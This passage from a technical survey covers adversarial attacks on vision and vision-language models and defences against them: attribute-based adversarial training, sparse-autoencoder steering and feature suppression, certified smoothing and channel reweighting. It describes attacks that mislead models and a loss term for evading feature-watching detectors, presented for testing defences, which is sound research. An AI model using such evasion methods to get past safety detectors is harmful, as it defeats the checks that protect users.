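In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) retested both methods on 13 newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and several from the Qwen3.5 family. They used 832 questions about driving, robot arms, physics and other practical scenes, and none of the attacks used access to the target model. Lou, Zheng and Zhao count every wrong answer as a successful attack, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the extra errors by the 67.1% of answers that were right without an attack.

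| Input | Wrong answers | Net share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 32.9% | – |
| AdvEDM, addition | 42.7% | 15% |
| Plain blending with a target picture | 44.8% | 18% |
| V-Attack | 47.9% | 22% |

Plain blending overlays a faint copy of the target picture on the original, without searching for the model's weaknesses. It did slightly more harm than AdvEDM's addition attack and nearly as much as V-Attack. The comparison isn't equal, because the blend is visible and has no pixel limit, but it shows that much of the damage doesn't require a precise attack on the model's internal features.

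The retest doesn't show whether the attacks changed one object without altering the rest of the image. Many of its questions concern movement or the next step in a task, and an added object may not affect the answer. Lou and colleagues think AdvEDM did less harm because it preserves the rest of the picture, as it was designed to. Still, a 70% success rate on older models with a known encoder doesn't reliably predict how often the same method will cause a wrong decision in a newer model.

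### Splitting activations into features

V-Attack and AdvEDM both steer towards or away from an object by comparing features with words or pictures. A sparse autoencoder offers a finer set of controls. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x, a list of numbers from one layer, as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, n_j$$

Here n<sub>j</sub> is the direction of feature j, f<sub>j</sub> is its strength, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and the total strength of the features, so most strengths end up at zero. Researchers deliberately use more features than the layer has units, because networks seem to pack many features into the same units, which is called superposition.

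Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder has three directions: "stripes" (1, 0), "grass" (0, 1) and "fur" (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be 3 of stripes plus 4 of grass, with a total strength of 7, or 5 of fur. The penalty favours fur because its total strength is lower. Turning fur down from 5 to 2 changes the activation to (1.2, 1.6), which the later layers then process. One risk is that the description with the lowest total strength may not be the one the network uses.

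Turning a feature up or down in this way is called steering. V-Attack and AdvEDM change the picture, but steering changes the activation directly, so a steering result doesn't show that a small change to the picture could produce the same activation.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how many features in CLIP work as controls. Their autoencoders turned 768 numbers per token into 49,152 features. They set one feature at a time to a very high strength on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. The steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1, which was the cut-off.

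In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features passed the test. In a sample of 12,000 features from one late layer, 1,322 passed, and about 100 of those moved nearly all the probability to a single word. Ordinary units passed at a similar rate, but there are far fewer of them. A sample of a quarter of the features gave control over about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the units.

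These figures describe what a feature does when forced to an extreme. The score also doesn't check whether the affected words are related, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would pass. A patch in a real picture can't be reduced to a few named features either, since 300 to 700 were typically active per patch in CLIP, compared with 20 to 50 per word fragment in GPT-2, an older language model.

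### Removing and replacing objects inside the model

Features from a vision encoder are hard to name. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reusing autoencoders trained on text, whose features already have labels. Its method, VISTA, trains the connecting network so that the text autoencoder can accurately reconstruct the image's tokens. The token for a patch showing a dog should then activate the text feature for "dog".

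VISTA removes an object by subtracting the object's direction from the tokens of the patches that cover it, and replaces an object by adding the direction of another one. Kravets and colleagues tried both edits on 100 COCO photographs in which the object filled 2% to 30% of the picture, and a language model judged the new descriptions. An edit was clean if the description contained no invented details. A replacement failed if the description still mentioned the old object or left out the new one.

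| Method | Operation | Clean edit | Edit with invented details | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | Removal | 47 | 49 | 4 |
| VISTA | Replacement | 59 | 28 | 13 |
| Same steering, without VISTA's training | Removal | 10 | 2 | 88 |
| Same steering, without VISTA's training | Replacement | 3 | 0 | 97 |

The last two rows are a good control, because the steering is identical and only the training of the connecting network differs.

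Removal worked more often than replacement (96 cases compared with 87), but it left a clean scene less often. AdvEDM's results show the same pattern, although it changes pixels and adds an object instead of replacing one. Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap that removal leaves. When they removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person there. A new object gives the language model something coherent to describe, so it is less likely to invent something.

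VISTA's preservation score penalizes invented details but not lost ones, so a very short description could count as clean. AdvEDM's preservation rate has the opposite fault, since it counts lost objects but not invented ones. A tester should list the non-target objects in the picture, then report how many the answer leaves out and how many false ones it adds.

VISTA's precision depended on the encoder. With DINOv2, which learned from images without text, the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay within the object's bounding box 93% of the time. With CLIP, it did so only 20% of the time, and removal failed in 78 of 100 cases. This fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that CLIP's patch features mix in information from the rest of the scene. AdvEDM's results are therefore a little surprising, since it uses those same patch features to locate objects. It may tolerate the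 imprecision because it selects a fifth of the image.

Kravets and colleagues could also change some attributes. Steering the patches on a dog changed the model's answer from awake to asleep, from happy to unhappy, or from safe to approach to unsafe. They give these three examples without a success rate.

To find out whether an altered picture can have the same effect as steering, a tester could record the steered tokens, then use PGD to search for a small pixel change that produces them. If the search fails, the steering result is evidence about the model's internal workings more than about its exposure to attack. The tester could also run a finished V-Attack picture through the autoencoder to check whether the "dog" feature weakened, the "cat" feature strengthened and the other features stayed the same.

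### Defences that use the same features

A defender can turn off a feature that carries a misleading signal. For example, CLIP may label a photograph of a dog as a tiger if somebody writes "tiger" on it. Joseph and colleagues added words to photographs and identified the last-layer features that became much more active, along with others that had similar directions. They set these 495 features, about 1% of the total, to zero. The table gives the accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading text. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that adds a learned token before the class name.

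| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Features set to zero | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Joseph and colleagues describe the result as the best so far, but on its own the method beats Defense-Prefix on only one of the three sets, by one point. The combination is the stronger result, at least on the third set.

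All three sets are older than the defence, so none of their pictures was made to evade it. An attacker who knew the 495 features could search for lettering that CLIP still reads but that hardly activates them. Attackers might also adapt to two newer defences. SAEgis, from May 2026, uses sparse autoencoders to detect attacks, and a method from October 2026 finds and suppresses the features that adversarial patches activate in models that control robots.

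To test such a defence properly, the attacker should include it in the search. If W is the set of features that the defence watches, the attacker can minimize

$$L_{\text{attack}}(x') + \lambda \sum_{j \in W} f_j(x')$$

and raise λ until the watched features stay quiet. The attack may still succeed, because the autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly and a harmful change can hide in the part it misses. For a detector, the tester should report how many attacks both fool the model and escape detection, at a fixed rate of false alarms. For a defence that suppresses features, the tester should run the attack with the suppression switched on, and measure how many ordinary answers the suppression spoils.

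## Training on images with altered attributes

The CLIP defence switches off features in a trained network without changing its weights. The more common defence is to train the network on altered images. Adversarial training works for attributes if the limit on pixel changes is replaced with a range for each attribute.

### A range instead of a pixel limit

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, made this substitution for five attributes and trained on them together with pixel noise. Their method, Generalized Adversarial Training or GAT, uses these ranges on ImageNet:

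| Edit | Range |
|---|---|
| Hue | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Rotation | −10° to 10° |
| Brightness | −0.2 to 0.2, added to every pixel value |
| Contrast | 0.7 to 1.3 times the original |
| Pixel noise | L∞ limit of 4/255 |

For an edit k with setting δ<sub>k</sub> and a range from α<sub>k</sub> to β<sub>k</sub>, the attack repeats

$$\delta_k \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[\alpha_k,\beta_k]}\left(\delta_k + s_k \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_k} L)\right), \qquad s_k = \frac{2.5\,(\beta_k-\alpha_k)}{2T}$$

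This is PGD on a single number, the setting. The clip keeps it inside its range. T is the number of steps, which is 7 in training, so the step for contrast is about 0.11. If lowering the contrast keeps raising the loss, the setting goes from 1.0 to 0.89, then to 0.79, and stops at the limit of 0.7.

The attack applies the edits one after another, so it also has to choose their order. Six edits can go in 720 orders. GAT searches for an order that increases the model's loss, using a table of weights with a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each edit. At each place, the attack applies every edit and blends the results according to the weights. It uses the gradient of the loss to determine which weights to raise, then converts the table into a single order.

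Training from scratch was unstable, so Hsiung and colleagues started from networks that already resisted pixel noise. On ImageNet, they used random orders to save time, but training still took about three days on 64 V100 GPUs, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours.

### Drops and final scores

The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The norm-trained network comes from the method of Mądry and colleagues.

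| Attack | Ordinary | Norm-trained | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Saturation | 72.5% | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| Rotation | 68.2% | 51.0% | 56.5% |
| Brightness | 69.2% | 53.6% | 57.7% |
| Contrast | 71.8% | 55.9% | 58.1% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 28.9% | 20.9% |

The hue attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 25.2 percentage points, the norm-trained network's by 24.3 and GAT's by 9.0. These losses are 33%, 39% and 15% of each network's clean accuracy. Training against pixel noise therefore gave no protection against the hue attack. Under attacks on each of the other four attributes, the norm-trained network lost more points than the ordinary one.

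GAT had the smallest drop for every attribute, but it started from a lower clean accuracy. The ordinary network still scored higher under four of the five single edits and tied with GAT on hue. For someone who expects one attribute to change at a time, and no pixel noise, the ordinary network is the better choice. GAT's advantage appears when edits combine:

| Edits | Ordinary | Norm-trained | GAT |
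|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue and saturation | 45.8% | 33.9% | 48.2% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation and brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| All five attributes | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| All five and pixel noise | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

GAT's clean accuracy is 16.1 points below the ordinary network's, but the norm-trained network was already 13.7 points below. Adding the attributes lowered clean accuracy by another 2.4 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.0 points. A developer who doesn't need protection from pixel noise may therefore be able to avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy. Training an ordinary network on the five attributes alone would test this.

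The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. On SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, GAT lowered a network's clean accuracy only from 95.4% to 93.4%, and raised its accuracy under the five combined attributes from 68.7% to 82.8%. Colour is little help in identifying a digit, so the network could presumably ignore it without losing much accuracy. On ImageNet, a lemon shifted towards orange may no longer look like a lemon, but training with hues from the whole colour wheel teaches the network to label it a lemon anyway.

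The hue scores may also be too high. With a range of 360 degrees, the formula gives steps of 64 degrees for T = 7 and 45 degrees for the T = 10 used in testing, so the search can easily skip the worst colour. GAT's accuracy under the hue attack varied by about 2.5 points between runs, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary network, which suggests that the search often missed the worst hue. Trying 72 hues, one every five degrees, would be a simple check.

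### What the search contributes

Training on random edits takes much less computation than searching for the worst ones. Hsiung and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, starting from a norm-trained network that had 8.1% accuracy under the five combined attributes. Further adversarial training on pictures with random attribute edits raised this to 47.5%, and GAT with random orders raised it to 67.8%, so random edits gave about two-thirds of GAT's improvement. The researchers generated the edited pictures in advance, and making new edits in each pass through the data might have raised accuracy further.

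Searching for the order during training added little. On a ResNet-50, it raised accuracy against attacks on the five attributes from 66.0% to 66.6%, and against attacks that also added pixel noise from 18.8% to 21.8%. Training took 28 hours instead of 16 on eight processors.

Order matters more in testing than in training. On ImageNet, choosing the worst order instead of a random one lowered the ordinary network's accuracy under attacks on the five attributes from 31.2% to 20.6%, and GAT's from 43.5% to 38.9%. Adding pixel noise last is usually more harmful than adding it first. Against the norm-trained network, a hue change followed by noise succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 64.6% in the reverse order. Noise added last can be fitted to the finished picture, whereas a colour change made after the noise may disturb it. A developer can therefore save time by training with random orders,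 but should search for the worst order when testing.

### The CARBEN leaderboard

The same group built a public benchmark, *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), which ranks networks by their accuracy under all six edits together. The table shows the top three CIFAR-10 entries at publication. The second and third are norm-trained networks whose training data included computer-generated images.

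| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Five attributes | Five attributes and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 85.37% | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
| Norm-trained, generated pictures | 85.64% | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
| Larger, 100 million generated pictures | 88.74% | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |

The larger norm-trained network was nine points more accurate than the smaller one under AutoAttack but almost five points less accurate under the attribute edits. Similarly, on ImageNet, a wide norm-trained network reached 38.14% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 9.82% under edits to the five attributes, where GAT reached 36.21%.

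Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading norm-trained CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and under composite attacks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.16 when the composite attacks changed only attributes and 0.38 when they also added pixel noise. With only ten networks, either figure is consistent with no relationship or a fairly strong one. The accuracies are better evidence that a good AutoAttack score doesn't imply robustness to attribute changes.

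Limiting the training changes by a perceptual measure, LPIPS, instead of a pixel norm did not protect networks against attribute attacks. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the LPIPS limit had 17.5% accuracy under attacks on the five attributes, compared with 21.3% for one trained with a pixel-norm limit and 44.2% for one with ordinary training.

GAT ranks first because the benchmark uses the same edits that GAT trains on. The leaderboard shows that GAT protects against those edits, but it can't show whether GAT also protects against blur, raindrops or eyeglasses.

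### When only the attributes are known

GAT needs an exact formula for each edit, and no formula exists for changing an object's material. *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2021) considers a developer who knows which attributes will vary when the model is used but has no images from that setting. For example, the developer may know that cameras will be tilted but not by how much.

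Their method, AGAT, relies on an image editor that takes attribute values as input. The editor can be a generator such as AttGAN, a geometric formula for rotation, scale and shift, or an approximate model of corruptions such as fog. Training has four steps:

1. The classifier learns from the original pictures.
2. AGAT takes a sample of those pictures and adjusts their attribute values α<sub>gen</sub> over several gradient steps.
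3. The editor draws the new pictures, and AGAT adds them to the training set.
4. The classifier continues training, and AGAT adds more pictures at regular intervals.

In the second step, the search lowers

$$L_{\text{cls}} - \beta\left(\lambda_1\|z-z_{\text{gen}}\|^2 + \lambda_2\|\alpha-\alpha_{\text{gen}}\|^2\right)$$

Here z and z<sub>gen</sub> are the classifier's internal features for the original and edited images, and α holds the original attribute values. L<sub>cls</sub> is low when the classifier gives the edited image its original label. The part in brackets grows as the features and attributes move away from their original values.

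Gokhale and colleagues present AGAT as a form of worst-case training, but this search looks for pictures that differ a lot from the original and that the classifier still labels correctly. That lowers the risk of training on pictures whose true label has changed. But the training set may miss the hardest pictures, the ones the classifier gets wrong, which GAT looks for.

CLEVR-Singles, a dataset made to test AGAT, consists of computer-drawn pictures that each show one block. The classifier must name the block's colour, while its size, shape, material and position may vary. In one test, all the training blocks are in the upper half of the picture and all the test blocks are in the lower half. AttGAN learns only from the training pictures, none of which has a block in the lower half, so it has no obvious way to draw one there. In another test, the training set includes small blocks at the upper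 left and large ones at the lower right, while the test set includes small blocks at the lower right, a combination AttGAN could produce from what it learned in training.

Gokhale and colleagues report that AGAT beat competing methods on CLEVR-Singles, rotated, scaled and shifted MNIST digits, and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The result still depends on the developer naming the right attributes. Luo and colleagues found that their attack, SIA, succeeded more often and in fewer steps when its generator controlled 20 facial attributes instead of 15, so an attacker with a longer list than the developer's has an advantage. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) argues that attribute edits alone do limited harm when few attributes are available, so it combines them with pixel changes, as GAT does.

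Training on generated edits need not reduce clean accuracy. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that this training improved accuracy on both clean pictures and pictures from a different source. The paper attributes the accuracy loss from norm-bounded training to the noisy pictures, which are distributed differently from clean ones. SIA's retraining barely changed the eyeglasses classifier's clean accuracy, which also suggests that GAT's large accuracy loss comes mainly from its pixel-noise training.

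### Robust training and backgrounds

Norm-bounded adversarial training may also make a network rely more on spurious features. These features appear with a label in the training images but are unrelated to what the label means, such as water behind a duck. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) uses a linear model to explain why this can happen.

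If a linear score has weights θ, an attack with limit ε in the L<sub>p</sub> norm can shift the score by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

For an L2 attack, this is ε times the L2 norm of the weights. For an L∞ attack, it is ε times the sum of their absolute values. For an L1 attack, which limits the summed size of all changes, it is ε times the largest absolute value. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small value of the corresponding norm.

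The table shows how far each attack can move the score in an invented example. An object feature equals 1 in every training picture of a class, and the weights must produce a score of 1. A background feature equals 1 in the first two rows and 3 in the last.

| Weights | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object 1, background 0 | 1.00ε | 1.00ε | 1.00ε |
| Object 0.5, background 0.5 | 0.50ε | 0.71ε | 1.00ε |
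| Object 0.5, background 0.17 | 0.50ε | 0.53ε | 0.67ε |

Spreading the score over both features weakens L1 and L2 attacks, because the attacker has to divide the budget between them. It doesn't weaken an L∞ attack, which can change every feature by the full ε at once, unless the background feature has larger values. The background then needs only a small weight, so changing it by ε affects the score less. In every case, the network that uses the background loses half its score if the background feature falls to zero.

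Simulations by Moayeri and colleagues gave the same pattern. Training against L1 and L2 attacks increased reliance on spurious features, but training against L∞ attacks did so only when those features had a larger scale than the genuine ones.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers on five sets of pictures, including ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual viewpoints, and Waterbirds, which combines birds with land or water backgrounds. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinary ones did, and the effect was stronger for L2 training than for L∞. Spurious features also improved accuracy under attack as long as they still matched the labels in the test pictures. High robust accuracy on a standard test set may therefore come partly from the backgrounds.

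*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026) builds on this finding but identifies counterexamples at smaller attack limits. This is consistent with the linear model, in which reliance on spurious features under L1 and L2 training grows with the limit. A developer can check a network by measuring how much its accuracy drops when image backgrounds are swapped, before and after robust training. GAT doesn't address this problem directly, because its hue and brightness edits change the object and background together and leave the link between them intact.

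### Guarantees for an attribute

Even a thorough search can miss the worst setting. Certified methods instead prove that no setting within a range changes the label. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) does this by adapting randomized smoothing, which was originally designed for pixel noise, to attributes.

For brightness, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds a random amount of brightness to each, and returns the most common label. Suppose the random amounts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has probability p<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up has probability p<sub>B</sub>, no brightness shift smaller than

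$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.2, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, R is about 0.26, which would cover GAT's whole brightness range.

The proof works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger or smaller shift, so shifting the picture only moves the centre of the random distribution. Cutting off pixel values at pure black or white breaks this rule, so the proof must exclude or account for it. Contrast changes, Gaussian blur and sideways shifts also combine simply. Rotation and scaling are harder, since rotating a picture twice blurs it slightly more than rotating it once. For these, TSS checks many closely spaced settings and bounds how much the picture can change between them.

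The probabilities are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. It covers only the smoothed classifier and the attributes in the proof. Separate certificates for brightness and contrast don't cover both edits made together. No exact formula describes adding eyeglasses or changing age, so a proof for these attributes could at best cover the images that one generator produces.

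Certification also takes more compute at run time, because every answer requires many passes through the network. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that certified defences against norm-bounded attacks are often slow, or less robust in actual tests than the best adversarially trained networks. Certification makes most sense where the important attribute has a simple formula and a wrong answer has serious consequences.

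### Diffusion models in robust training

The best recent results in training against norm-bounded attacks come from networks that also train on pictures made by diffusion models. Huang, Chen and Lin also use a diffusion model's internal features. They add a little noise to each training picture, pass it through a frozen diffusion model and record these features. The classifier then trains on an attacked version of the picture, with an extra penalty if its features don't match the recorded ones.

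They tested the method on ImageNet with ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images. They trained all four versions only against L∞ noise.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, L∞ 4/255 | AutoAttack, L2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 71.91% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| With feature matching | 74.53% | 51.77% | 44.65% |
| With generated pictures | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
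| With both | 76.30% | 56.42% | 47.64% |

Feature matching helped more against L2 noise, which was not used in training, than against L∞ noise. It also raised clean accuracy and made training on ImageNet only about 13% slower. A full run takes roughly 130 GPU-hours on H100s, which are much faster than the V100s used for GAT. A network trained this way might be a better starting point for attribute training than the network GAT started from, which had a clean accuracy of 62.4%.

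The gains may not extend to attribute changes, because L∞ and L2 attacks are both forms of pixel noise. On CARBEN, the network trained on the most generated images did worse against attribute changes than the smaller network, although the difference in size may also have contributed. Huang, Chen and Lin found that classifiers built on diffusion features were less sensitive to high-frequency noise than ordinary classifiers. A shift in brightness or colour changes mostly low frequencies, so this lower sensitivity may not help against it. Testing the newest norm-trained networks on the GAT edits would show whether the gains carry over.

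Another approach uses less compute by training only a small classifier on top of a frozen diffusion model, without adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) reported 46% accuracy under AutoAttack for one such classifier on CIFAR-10. The model adds random noise to each input image, which can make an attack's gradients unreliable. When Huang, Chen and Lin averaged the attack's gradients over many random draws, accuracy fell to 17.3%.

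The original results already gave reason for doubt, because another classifier tested by Yagoda and colleagues kept 44% accuracy under APGD but 56% under AutoAttack, which includes APGD and should be at least as strong. Any attribute defence that uses randomness, such as smoothing or random colour changes before classification, needs to be tested with an attack that averages over it.

### Which attributes to train on and which to hold out

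A developer can start by measuring how much accuracy an ordinary network loses when each attribute changes, over ranges realistic for the intended use. On ImageNet, changes in hue caused by far the largest drop, but ordinary cameras don't shift hue by 180 degrees. A range of 20 degrees may cause a much smaller drop, and training on that range carries less risk of teaching the network to ignore colours that define an object.

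To search for the worst case with seven steps for each of six edits, GAT needs 42 gradient computations per picture before it updates the weights, while PGD with seven steps needs seven. Random edits need none, and they produced most of the improvement on CIFAR-10. It makes sense to train on random edits first and then search only over attributes for which the worst setting still does much more harm than a random one. Pixel noise should be included only if an attacker could plausibly add it, because training on it lowers accuracy on clean images.

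To test whether protection carries over to new edits, the developer should keep some edits out of both training and the choice of training settings. These should include at least one whole attribute, one combination of trained attributes, and a stronger version of a trained attribute. The stronger version matters because protection can end just beyond the training range, as it did for the eyeglasses classifier that Luo and colleagues retrained.

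The held-out attribute should also differ in kind from the trained ones. Changing brightness or contrast alters every pixel value by a simple rule, so protection that carries over from one to the other is weak evidence of protection against blur or a new background. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) found that training on elastic distortions, wave distortions and occlusion (hiding part of the picture) protected best against unseen changes. These edits bend or cover the object, which may keep a network from relying too much on any one part of it.

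For each held-out edit, the developer should report the drop in accuracy and the final accuracy beside those of an ordinary network. The developer should also report AutoAttack and background-swap results to show whether the training made the network worse in other ways. If the drop on a held-out attribute is no smaller than before, the developer should list the trained attributes and their ranges in any claim of robustness.

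## Training a network to reweight its own features

Adversarial training influences a network's features only through the pictures it learns from. Other defences add a small module that strengthens some internal features and weakens others as the network processes a picture. These defences are based on the assumption that attacks work through particular features, so a network could resist an attack by relying less on them.

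### Useful features that break easily

The best-known argument for this assumption is in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019). The paper argues that attacks work through non-robust features, the useful but fragile patterns that people can't make sense of. On this account, an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a cat adds faint patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

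In one experiment, researchers trained networks only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class that the attack had aimed for. The networks then classified new, ordinary images well. The training labels looked wrong to a person, so the networks must have learned something useful from the adversarial changes. In another experiment, removing non-robust features from the training images made networks harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), several research groups, some initially sceptical, replicated and extended these findings. Shared non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on similar data.

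Researchers still disagree about how useful these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a feature is truly useful only if it also helps networks trained by other methods. But ordinary accuracy fell in the second experiment, which suggests that any defence that simply discards non-robust features may also reduce it.

### More features than a layer has room for

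*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) looks instead at how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 units has 20 independent directions, but it can represent 100 features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and sparse autoencoders try to untangle it. Superposition works well when few features are active at once, because the overlaps then seldom cause confusion. An attacker can exploit the overlaps by changing many features together.

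Suppose that one feature supports the right answer and that 25 others each overlap with it by 0.2, so that changing one of them by 1 shifts the reading of the first by 0.2. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the reading of the first feature can move by up to ε + 25 × 0.2 × ε, or 6ε, compared with ε if there were no overlaps.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but was tentative about extending this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the main one. In toy networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet-18, they report only that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. Superposition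 in a real network could therefore fall as a by-product of whatever makes the network robust.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the two explanations. Robust training drops non-robust features, so fewer features compete for the same space. The evidence comes from a toy network that compresses 100 features x into 20 numbers and then tries to rebuild them:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

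ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and a feature counts as dropped if its column is shorter than 0.01. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of those levels, an ordinarily trained network dropped none.

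The set-up makes this result likely. The loss is squared error, so a feature 30 times weaker counts about 900 times less, and the network loses little by dropping it. The attack could also change the input by an L2 distance of about 1, according to the paper's formula, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The test shows that adversarial training drops features too weak to survive the attack, but it doesn't show that those features help a classifier, because the toy network has no labels to predict. Elimadi acknowledges these limits and proposes testing real networks with sparse autoencoders.

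### Good features that long training removes

Robust training can also remove features that a classifier needs. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They calculated how much each feature in the last layer adds to the logit of the correct class, and averaged these contributions over the attacked images in each class. If two classes have similar lists of contributions, the network uses many of the same features for both. They added up the positive similarities over all pairs of classes to score how much the network uses shared features.

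| Point in training, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Shared-feature score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust version | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| End of training | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The score and the robust accuracy rose and then fell together. Wei and colleagues explain the fall using the example of wheels, which help to separate a car from a frog or a ship but also raise the logit for "truck". Early in training, the benefit outweighs the harm. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying instead on something that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. This leaves the network with less evidence for classifying new pictures.

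They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model with three classes. When the allowed attack strength exceeds a certain threshold, training sets the weight on shared features to zero, even though a positive weight would make correct answers under attack more likely. Soft labels, which give some probability to related classes, raise that threshold. In a real network trained with soft labels from a second network, the score had hardly fallen by the end of training.

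The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and in a vision transformer. But most of this evidence is correlational. Long training also makes a network memorize its training pictures, and soft labels may reduce that memorization too. A stronger test would keep the ordinary labels, force the network to continue using shared features, and check whether robust accuracy still fell. Whatever the explanation, it makes sense for developers to save the network regularly during training and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy on a separate set of pictures.

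### Modules that turn channels up or down

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of channels. A channel maps how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the picture. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (2021), adversarial images activate channels more strongly and more evenly than ordinary images do. Adversarial training corrects the excess strength but not the evenness, so Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) learns to turn down the redundant channels during adversarial training.

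*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each channel by a number that depends on the channel's relevance to the prediction. A channel supports a class if its last-layer weight for that class is positive, and opposes it if the weight is negative. On attacked pictures, adversarial training strengthens the supporting channels and weakens the opposing ones. In classes that the network defended well, such as cars, the most active channels tended to have the largest weights, but in weaker classes they did not. *CIFS* aims to improve this match. The true label is unknown when the network is in use, so *CIFS* has to estimate relevance from the network's own prediction. If the attack has already changed that prediction, *CIFS* may strengthen the wrong channels.

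Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), from 2023, tries to repair suspect features instead of discarding them, because they may still contain useful information. A learned mask separates robust from non-robust features, and a small extra network adjusts the non-robust ones.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* that such extra networks make it hard to tell where the robustness comes from. Their module, A3, has few learned parameters and relies mostly on a fixed formula. It can weaken harmful signals (attenuation) or strengthen them (amplification). The finished classifier uses only attenuation. During training, amplification produces a deliberately bad version of the features as a negative example.

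### How A3 scales the channels

A3 first averages each channel over the picture and uses a learned matrix to turn these averages into a mask m, with a value close to 0 or 1 for every channel. If a<sub>c</sub> is the total magnitude of channel c, the module computes

$$s_1 = \sum_c a_c, \qquad s_2 = \sum_c a_c m_c, \qquad f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

The scale is f for masked channels and 1 − f for the others. Attenuation multiplies each channel by one minus its scale, and amplification multiplies it by one plus its scale.

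Suppose four channels have magnitudes 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the mask covers the first two. Then s<sub>1</sub> is 10 and s<sub>2</sub> is 7, so f is ln 8 / ln 11, or 0.867, and 1 − f is 0.133.

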